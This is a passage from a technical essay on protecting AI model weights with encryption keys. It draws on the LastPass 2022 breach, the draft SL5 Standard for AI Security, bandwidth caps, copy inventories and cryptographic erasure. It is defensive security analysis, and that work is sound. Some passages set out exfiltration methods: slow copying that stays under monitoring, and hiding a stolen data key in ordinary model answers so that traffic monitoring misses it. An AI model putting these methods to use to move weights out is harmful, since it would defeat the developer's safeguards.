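| August 11, 2022 | An alert leads LastPass to an intruder using a software developer's laptop. The intruder takes 14 of about 200 source code repositories, including the encrypted backup key. |
| August 12 | LastPass opens a formal investigation. On the same day, an intruder compromises the home computer of one of the four senior employees and captures the password to that person's vault. |
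| August 16–18 | LastPass replaces its Amazon access keys. |
| August 19 | An intruder starts copying the backups. |
| August 20 | An intruder exports the contents of the employee's work vault. |
| September 15 | LastPass says it has no evidence that the first intrusion involved access to customer data or vaults. |
| September 22 | The copying ends. |
| October 15 | Amazon's monitoring raises an alert. Because of confusion over who should handle it, LastPass's security team does not learn of it until November 2. |
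| November 30 | LastPass reports a possible theft of personal data to the ICO. |
| December 22 | LastPass tells customers that someone has copied their vaults. |

The ICO has no proof that the same person or group carried out both intrusions. It also gives conflicting dates for the theft of the keys from the vault. In one passage it dates the theft of both the access key and the wrapping key to August 12, and in another it dates the export to August 20, after LastPass had replaced the access keys. It also records unauthorised access to the vault on August 19, 20 and 22. August 19 or later fits better, because an access key taken on August 12 should have stopped working by August 18.

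### The keys LastPass changed, and when

LastPass first replaced the credentials that the intruder could have read directly in the stolen code, and then the access keys. It did not replace the backup key, because that key was encrypted and the wrapping key was stored elsewhere. But the intruder took the encrypted key from one machine and the wrapping key from another, as a mobile adversary does with shares. Keeping the backup key would have been reasonable if the attack had ended with the developer's laptop.

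Replacing the access keys failed for a different reason. An intruder had already captured the password to the employee's vault, and the vault contained a working access key when the intruder emptied it. Similarly, in the 1995 refresh protocol, an intruder who is still on a custodian's machine receives that custodian's new share.

If the intruder first opened the vault on August 19, LastPass had eight days after the first alert in which a small change could have prevented the theft. It could have encrypted the same backup key under a new wrapping key and deleted the old wrapping key from all four vaults. Nothing in the vault could then have decrypted the backup key in the stolen repository. If the intruder opened the vault on August 12, LastPass had only a day to do this. Replacing the backup key and rewriting the backups would have worked on either timeline, provided LastPass finished before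 August 19 and the intruder could not also get the new key.

LastPass eventually replaced the backup key during a six-week rebuild of the environment that the first intruder had reached. The ICO gives no exact date for the change. Replacing the key could at best have prevented further downloads, because S3 had decrypted the backups as it sent them and the thief no longer needed the key.

The ICO objected to two LastPass practices that made the second intrusion easier. LastPass let senior employees open their work vaults on personal devices and link their work and personal accounts so that one master password opened both. The ICO did not fine LastPass for changing keys too slowly.

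### Guessing the passwords to stolen vaults

The customers' passwords had another layer of encryption. The customer's device calculates each vault's key from a master password that LastPass never receives. It hashes the password many times, 100,100 by default in 2022, so that each guess takes longer. The thief copied the encrypted vault data of 1,216,107 people in the UK, along with the unencrypted web addresses of the sites they used.

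A thief with a copy of a vault can keep guessing its master password for years, and no server can limit the number of attempts. The readable web addresses may also help the thief choose which vaults to attack first, such as those of people who use cryptocurrency exchanges.

LastPass has since raised the default to 600,000 rounds, which makes each guess about six times slower. Adopting the new setting or choosing a new master password helps protect only a customer's current vault, because the stolen copy keeps the old setting and still opens with the old password. In December 2022, LastPass told customers who had followed its default settings that guessing their master password would take "millions of years". It suggested that others consider changing the passwords saved in their vaults, which does help because the websites then reject the stolen ones.

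Some secrets are harder to replace, such as the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet. If a customer saved one in their vault, anyone who opens the vault can spend the money, and the owner's only defence is to move it to a new wallet first. According to ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach*, an investigator known as ZachXBT found that hackers stole $12.38 million in cryptocurrency from LastPass users on December 16 and 17, 2024, more than two years after the backup theft. TechRadar's *ICO levies £1.2 million fine against LastPass* also reports that researchers have linked a string of six-figure cryptocurrency thefts to the breach.

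These attributions are plausible but not certain. The ICO found no evidence that the thief had read the encrypted contents of any vault, or that customers had suffered material damage. Its investigation covered only LastPass's individual customers in the UK, so it does not rule out thefts from others. But the victims might have lost their wallet keys in some other way, such as through the phishing that LastPass warned about after the breach.

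### What a developer can still revoke

The two breaches turned out differently because someone other than the thief checks a signature. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft, which could refuse them. Someone who has an encrypted file and its key can decrypt it on their own computer without anyone's approval.

| What the thief has | Who can refuse it | Effect of changing the key or password |
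|---|---|---|
| A key that signs login tokens | Every service that checks the tokens | New forged tokens stop working |
| An access key for cloud storage | The storage provider | Further downloads stop |
| A password from a vault | The website | The thief can no longer log in with it |
| An encrypted file and its key | Nobody | None on the stolen file |
| Unencrypted model weights | Nobody | None |

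After a break-in, a developer should therefore start with the credentials that a server checks, because replacing them can stop further copying of checkpoints. It should replace them from a clean machine and store the new ones where the intruder cannot reach them, or it will repeat LastPass's mistake. It can then deal with the wrapping keys and data keys.

A stolen checkpoint is safer than a stolen vault in one respect, because its data key is random and the thief has to steal it rather than guess a password. But if the thief gets the key, the developer has no remedy comparable to changing the website passwords stored in a vault.

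Signed checkpoints need more care than login tokens because a user whose token stops working can log in again, while a checkpoint may carry the same signature for years. If a thief steals the signing key and the developer retires it, loading software will reject genuine checkpoints along with forged ones. The developer then has to check each checkpoint against a hash stored elsewhere and sign it again with a new key. For the 300 archived checkpoints in the running example, re-signing would be quick, but checking the hashes means reading all 4.2 petabytes.

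The LastPass theft also suggests that a checkpoint's size may protect it less than one would hope. The copying lasted 34 days, and the alert that exposed it came more than three weeks after it ended. In 34 days, a thief could copy 2 TB of weights at about 5.4 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. A limit on transfer speed would have to be very low to prevent this, so a developer should also monitor the total amount each account downloads over several weeks.

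Two breaches cannot show how often old keys lead to thefts, or how many thefts rotation has prevented. These two became public because something went badly wrong. If a thief steals a retired key and can't use it, there may be nothing to investigate. Much of the evidence also comes from Microsoft and LastPass themselves. Neither case tests a split key, and in both the thief needed only one stolen copy of the crucial key.

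## The draft SL5 standard and the many copies of a checkpoint

The LastPass thief copied backups for 34 days. To prevent slow thefts like that, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, version 0.1, March 2026) proposes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding a model's weights. It also sets rules for who may use the keys and where the keys may be.

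Security Level 5 (SL5) is protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although according to the acknowledgments this doesn't imply endorsement. A web edition updated on June 4 is still version 0.1.

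### What the draft requires

Developers would keep the weights of their most capable models in Weight Enclaves. An enclave is a group of machines in a single facility. It exchanges limited traffic with a larger research network, which has no outside connections. Only software that the developer has tested and signed may run in an enclave, and staff may not write and run code there interactively.

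The draft SL5 standard requires each accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) in an enclave to have a secure element, a protected component that stores keys where the host computer cannot read them. The weights arrive encrypted, and the accelerator decrypts them inside its own memory. An intruder who controls a machine that loads the checkpoint would therefore have to extract the key from the chip, whereas in an ordinary data centre the intruder can copy the unencrypted data key.

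Thiergart and colleagues don't specify how the data key reaches the chip. With the running example's split wrapping key, it could work like this:

1. The accelerator signs a report of its identity and software with a key built into the hardware. This step, called attestation, is in the draft.
2. Three custodians check the report. Each computes part of the unwrapping and encrypts the result so that only this accelerator can read it.
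3. The accelerator combines the three results and stores the data key in its secure element.

No custodian or host computer would then see the plain data key. But a 2 TB model needs at least ten accelerators with 200 GB of memory each, and if they all receive the same data key, breaking into one exposes the whole checkpoint. The developer could encrypt each accelerator's slice under its own data key, so that a key from one chip decrypts only a tenth of the weights.

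The manufacturer may burn the accelerator's built-in identity key permanently into the chip, in which case nobody can rotate it. Someone who extracted the key could impersonate the accelerator and ask the custodians for data keys. The developer can block this by adding the chip to a list of identities that the custodians refuse.

Suitable chips may take years to arrive. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on a protected area of the host's processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They advise developers to approach chip makers while a chip is still being designed.

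The draft also requires dual authorization, in which two people must approve certain actions. Each developer chooses the actions, with emphasis on those that involve protected models or their keys. At least one of the people approving an operation on weights must have SenL-5 clearance, the highest of five levels. In a three-of-five split, any three custodians can use the key, so at least three of the five need that clearance. Otherwise, three custodians without it could use the key on their own.

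A developer can enforce dual authorization by splitting a key or by using approval software. Splitting the key is stronger because an intruder needs enough shares to use it. Approval software typically controls a system that can use the whole key, so an intruder who takes over that system can skip the approvals.

The underlying NIST control suggests rotating dual-authorization duties among staff to make collusion harder. With a split key, every change of duties requires a resharing, and the outgoing custodians may keep their old shares. If five custodians hand over to five others every quarter, four complete groups leave in a year, and any three members of one group who kept their shares could rebuild the wrapping key. Replacing one custodian at a time, and changing the wrapping key before too many have left, would reduce this risk.

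### No rule on key rotation or backups

The draft has no rule on how often to change keys, when to refresh shares, or how to protect checkpoint backups. It mentions splitting a key only as one way to enforce dual authorization.

This probably reflects the draft's scope more than a judgment that such rules are unnecessary. The draft is a set of additions to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. This version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, whereas a developer can write a rotation schedule in a week. Thiergart and colleagues expect most controls from existing high-security frameworks to apply as well. NIST's control for key management, SC-12, leaves the details to each organisation. The draft refers to SC-12 once, in connection with signing software, and adds nothing to it.

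Other guidance for AI developers is less specific about keys. RAND, a US research organisation, introduced the term SL5 in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* describes SL5 as the highest of the report's several security thresholds and proposes a national programme to make it achievable. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* is a more practical list of controls. For deployed models, it recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit, using hardware-based encryption, and storing weights on secure servers instead of local devices. None of these controls covers changing the keys. RAND's fuller list adds isolated storage for the weights.

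NIST is preparing additions to SP 800-53 for AI systems, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, and plans to cover model weights. For now, a developer has to combine general guidance on keys with AI guidance that mostly concerns where the weights are and who can access them.

### What a bandwidth cap does to the value of a key

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, so that stealing the weights would take an attacker unacceptably long even if nobody noticed the attempt. They don't specify the rate, which would depend on the model's size and the threats the developer expects.

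Suppose the limit is 1 MB per second, an illustrative figure:

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | 162 days |
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 TB | 23 days |
| Weights compressed to about four bits each | 0.53 TB | 6 days |
| Data keys for 300 checkpoints | 9,600 bytes | 10 milliseconds |
| One data key | 32 bytes | 32 microseconds |

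The limit has to be based on the size of the smallest version of the model that a thief would want, not the size of the stored file. A thief who controls a machine inside the enclave could quantize the weights (store each one in fewer bits) and send out the smaller file. For 0.53 TB to take a year to send, the developer would need a limit of about 17 kB per second.

A limit that low also restricts legitimate use. If each token (a word or piece of a word) averages four bytes, 17 kB per second allows about 4,200 tokens per second for everyone outside the enclave combined. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or by processing results inside the enclave. They acknowledge that a bandwidth limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need.

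No practical limit on outbound data can stop the theft of a data key. Written as 64 hexadecimal characters, the key is about as long as a short sentence, so a thief could hide it in an ordinary answer. A thief could also send the whole key by altering one bit in each of 256 answers, and traffic monitoring would detect nothing unusual.

A thief who has sent out the data key still needs the ciphertext, which is as large as the plaintext. If all copies are inside enclaves, the thief must bring one out through the same limit. But if an encrypted copy exists elsewhere, the thief can take that one as fast as its storage allows. The 2017 exfiltration attack on rewrapping works this way, and an enclave makes it more attractive because the small key is now much easier to remove than the weights.

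The draft itself creates such copies. Transfers too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, and a disk on a truck is outside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues require physical safeguards for the media but don't say which key should encrypt them. If the disk carries an exact copy of the stored ciphertext, anyone who copies it in transit can use a data key stolen years later. A temporary key avoids this:

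1. The receiving enclave creates a key pair for this transfer only and sends the public key to the sending enclave through the developer's internal network.
2. The sender checks that the public key is genuine, encrypts the checkpoint under a fresh data key, wraps that key with the public key, and writes both to the disk.
3. The receiver decrypts the checkpoint inside its enclave, verifies it and encrypts it under another data key.
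4. Both enclaves erase the transfer's data key, and the receiver erases its temporary private key.

Nobody can then decrypt a 2 TB copy of the disk, provided both enclaves erased the keys and no backup includes them.

Re-encryption can also interrupt a theft. Suppose an intruder has the data key and access to the enclave's storage, but not to the accelerators, and is sending out ciphertext at 1 MB per second. If the developer re-encrypts the weights under a new data key on the tenth day, the intruder can read only the roughly 43% already sent out. Re-encryption protects the rest only if the intruder can't get the new key too, and it doesn't stop someone who is sending out plaintext.

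### Where the copies are

A key change affects only the copies on which somebody carries it out. One model may exist in all of these places:

| Copy | What protects it | What a key change does |
|---|---|---|
| Main copy in storage | A data key, wrapped under the custodians' key | Rewrapping and re-encryption both reach it |
| Replica at another site | The same keys or its own | Nothing, until the developer repeats the change there |
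| Earlier or locked version | The keys in use at the time | Nothing, unless the developer can change that version separately |
| Offline backup | The keys in use at the time | Nothing, until somebody fetches and rewrites it |
| Transfer disk | A temporary key or the checkpoint's own data key | Nothing, unless somebody recovers the disk |
| Cached copy on a serving machine | The machine's disk encryption, if it has any | Nothing |
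| Weights in accelerator memory | The chip's isolation and tamper protection | Nothing |
| Quantized version | Usually its own data key | Nothing, until the developer changes that key too |
| Fine-tuned version | Usually its own data key | Nothing, until the developer changes that key too |

The two copies on serving machines, which run the model for its users, are the hardest to protect with keys. The accelerator needs plaintext weights to compute, so Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection for its memory and processing cores. If a developer is running 500 instances of the model, re-encrypting the stored checkpoint changes none of the 500 sets of weights in memory. Unlike the copies in memory, a cached copy on disk survives a restart, and the people managing the keys may not know it exists.

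Quantized and fine-tuned versions are easy to leave out because they have different names and often belong to different teams. But a quantized version can do most of what the original can in about a quarter of the space, and a fine-tuned version, which the developer has trained further, usually keeps most of the original's abilities. If a developer re-encrypts the original after a suspected theft but forgets one of these versions on the same storage, the intruder can take that version instead.

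For each copy, the developer should record the location, the data key, the wrapping key and the planned deletion date. The list should include test copies and those sent to partners. It will probably be incomplete, because people make copies for convenience and forget them. The draft's enclaves make copies that leave them easier to track, because large files can leave only on physical media, which a developer can count more easily than downloads.

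### Erasing data by destroying its key

Cryptographic erasure can make every encrypted copy of a checkpoint unreadable at once, including vault backups and stolen copies, but only if every copy of the key is destroyed.

The draft second revision of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (July 2025), a guide to removing data from storage, classes the method as a form of "purge", which should prevent recovery even with advanced laboratory techniques while leaving the device usable. The method typically takes a fraction of a second. According to the draft, it may be the only workable option for cloud storage, because customers cannot access the physical disks.

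Among the conditions in the July draft are these:

- The owner encrypted all the data before storing it. Data that reached the disk earlier may still be there as plaintext.
- The owner knows where the keys are and can erase those locations.
- The owner erases every copy of the data key.
- If other keys wrap the data key, the owner can erase those too.

The draft warns against relying on the method for devices whose contents or keys have been backed up or escrowed (left with another party for safekeeping), unless the organisation is very sure how those keys were stored and managed. NIST published the final version on September 26, 2025. According to NIST's announcement, it covers more types of keys and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable. The final guide still warns about keys that have been backed up, escrowed or stored externally, according to a summary by BitRaser,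 which sells erasure software.

A split wrapping key is in effect held in escrow by five people. To destroy it, the developer has to make sure that no more than two shares survive from any epoch. After five years of monthly refreshes, that means accounting for about sixty sets of shares. The developer also has to find any whole copy of the key.

Destroying the wrapping key makes all 300 archived checkpoints unreadable. To erase only one, the developer can destroy every copy of that checkpoint's data key, wrapped or plain. The wrapped copies are usually stored beside the ciphertext, so each replica and backup may have one. A thief who copied the ciphertext probably has one too. In that case, the developer has to rewrap the other checkpoints' data keys under a new wrapping key and then destroy the old wrapping key.

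Even a 32-byte share can be hard to erase. Flash drives spread writes over spare memory that the user can't address, so overwriting a file may leave the old contents elsewhere on the drive. NIST gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, only 900 GB of which the user can access. A custodian who overwrites an old share on an ordinary laptop could therefore unknowingly leave it recoverable, making the share refresh less effective.

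Custodians can avoid this by encrypting each share under a small key inside a security chip and replacing that key at every refresh. The old encrypted share may stay on the drive, but nobody can decrypt it once the chip has erased the old key. The chip is designed to erase keys so that nobody can recover them, which is called zeroization. Backups are still a danger if they contain a copy of the share that can be read without the chip.

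A developer can't easily test whether cryptographic erasure has worked. The ciphertext looks the same before and after, and a failed attempt to decrypt it doesn't prove that nobody else has the key. The developer has to rely on records of where the key was and who destroyed each copy. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, reports that cloud providers by default destroy drives that leave their data centres, and don't generally trust the drives' own cryptographic erasure. A developer that encrypts checkpoints before writing them to a drive depends less on the drive's features, but has to manage all the key copies itself.

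### Old keys and recoverable backups

A developer needs backups it can restore, but each key it keeps to restore them can also open a stolen copy. The simplest compromise is to let old keys and old backups expire together. If the developer deletes every backup after 90 days, it can destroy a retired wrapping key 90 days after replacing it. Until then, anyone with the old key and a backup can read the checkpoint. This method doesn't suit a finished model that the developer wants to preserve for ten years, or one under a retention lock.

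For long-term backups, the developer could store the ciphertext on offline disks or tapes and keep the 300 wrapped data keys separately, in a catalogue of less than 30 KB. The custodians could then change the wrapping key by rewrapping the catalogue entries, without fetching any disks or tapes. Separate storage also means that a thief who steals a disk or tape gets no wrapped keys.

The catalogue then needs backups, since losing it would mean losing the whole archive. Old copies raise the same conflict, because they contain the data keys wrapped under the old wrapping key. But replacing 30 KB in three or four known places is much easier than replacing 4.2 petabytes. The developer should bind each entry to its checkpoint, so that an intruder can't swap entries unnoticed, and should occasionally restore a tape to confirm that it still matches the catalogue.

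Destroying keys can also be an attack. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect availability as well as secrecy, and an intruder who could erase the wrapping key would destroy the archive faster than any program could delete it. Key destruction should therefore require dual authorization and a waiting period before it becomes final. After a theft, this waiting period delays when the stolen copy becomes unreadable. The developer can reduce the risk by disabling the old key immediately and keeping what remains of it offline until the period ends.

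### Which operation suits which event

The best response depends on what has happened, or what the developer suspects:

| Event | Share refresh | Resharing | Rewrapping | Re-encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled renewal | Yes | Not needed | From time to time | When a data key reaches its limit |
| A custodian leaves | Not enough to fill the vacancy | Yes | If leavers could rebuild the key, or one has seen it whole | If the leaver may have data keys |
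| Someone may have the wrapping key | No help | No help | Yes, under an independent key | If they may also have wrapped data keys |
| Someone may have a data key | No help | No help | No help | Yes |
| Someone has copied the ciphertext | Yes, while the old key exists | No help, unless a custodian is a suspect | Only as a step towards destroying the old key | Yes, followed by destroying the old keys |
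| Someone has copied the plaintext | No help | No help | No help | No help |

If the wrapping key may have leaked, the developer will usually need the last column as well, because the intruder has probably copied the wrapped data keys.

The response to copied ciphertext is less obvious. Re-encryption can't change the stolen copy, but it lets the developer destroy the old data key before the thief gets it. If the thief may also have the wrapped data key, the full response is:

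1. The custodians create a new wrapping key and split it.
2. The developer re-encrypts the stolen checkpoint under a new data key, makes new backups of it, and wraps the data key under the new wrapping key.
3. The custodians rewrap the data keys of all other checkpoints.
4. After testing that everything opens, the developer destroys the old data key and the custodians destroy the old wrapping key, including shares from earlier epochs.

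Re-encryption is quick on fast storage, but finding all the copies of the old keys may take weeks, and the developer can never be completely certain of having found every one. The search is still worth doing, because a thief who keeps the old ciphertext can wait years for a mistake that exposes a key.

### The dispute over scheduled changes

The table's first row is the most disputed, because organisations disagree about whether to replace an encryption key when nothing seems to be wrong. Few people would argue for keeping a key in use once they know it was stolen.

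Barker and Barker favour changing keys on a schedule because the theft of a key may go unnoticed. Google Cloud favours it because it limits what one stolen key can decrypt. Amazon Web Services, however, sees no security benefit in rotation that keeps the old key material.

An example shows what is at stake. Suppose a developer saves 60 checkpoints a year for five years, each with its own data key, and a thief secretly obtains the wrapping key at the end of the second year. In the fifth year, the thief copies the storage, including the wrapped data keys:

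| The developer's practice | Checkpoints the thief can open |
|---|---|
| Never changes the wrapping key | 300 |
| Uses a new wrapping key each year for new checkpoints only | 60 |
| Uses a new wrapping key each year, rewraps everything and deletes the old wrapped keys | 0 |

Google's argument is strong here, because the newest models are probably the most valuable and annual rotation protects all the models from the last three years. The third practice, rewrapping every data key, protects against a thief who reaches the storage later, but it makes the current wrapping key more valuable. If the thief had also copied the wrapped data keys at the end of the second year, they would have got all 120 that existed then, because the developer had moved them all to the current wrapping key. With the second practice, they would have got only the 60 from that year.

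The example also assumes that the thief can get the whole wrapping key. Amazon considers this very unlikely for keys in its hardware, but its assessment doesn't apply to a key split among five people with laptops and backups. But monthly share refreshes take almost no effort and already make it much harder to collect three matching shares. Replacing the wrapping key on a schedule adds protection mainly if someone has obtained the whole key unnoticed or if former custodians have kept their shares.

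The arguments against scheduled key changes are mostly practical. Changing keys by hand may expose them, as Barker and Barker warn, and a mistake can cause an outage, as happened at Microsoft, or destroy a wrapping key that is still needed. These are good reasons to automate the work and keep the old key for a while, but they don't justify never changing it. A developer that has never replaced its wrapping key would have to do it for the first time during an emergency, with an intruder possibly still in its systems.

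For finished checkpoints, scheduled re-encryption is harder to justify. It takes days for a large archive and exposes the plaintext to another machine each time. It helps only if someone has secretly obtained a data key but not yet the ciphertext. That may be a realistic danger where many people handle data keys, and a remote one where the keys stay inside accelerators. Developers could still rehearse the procedure with little effort by re-encrypting one unimportant checkpoint each quarter, destroying its old data key, and checking whether any replica or backup still opens with a surviving copy of that key.
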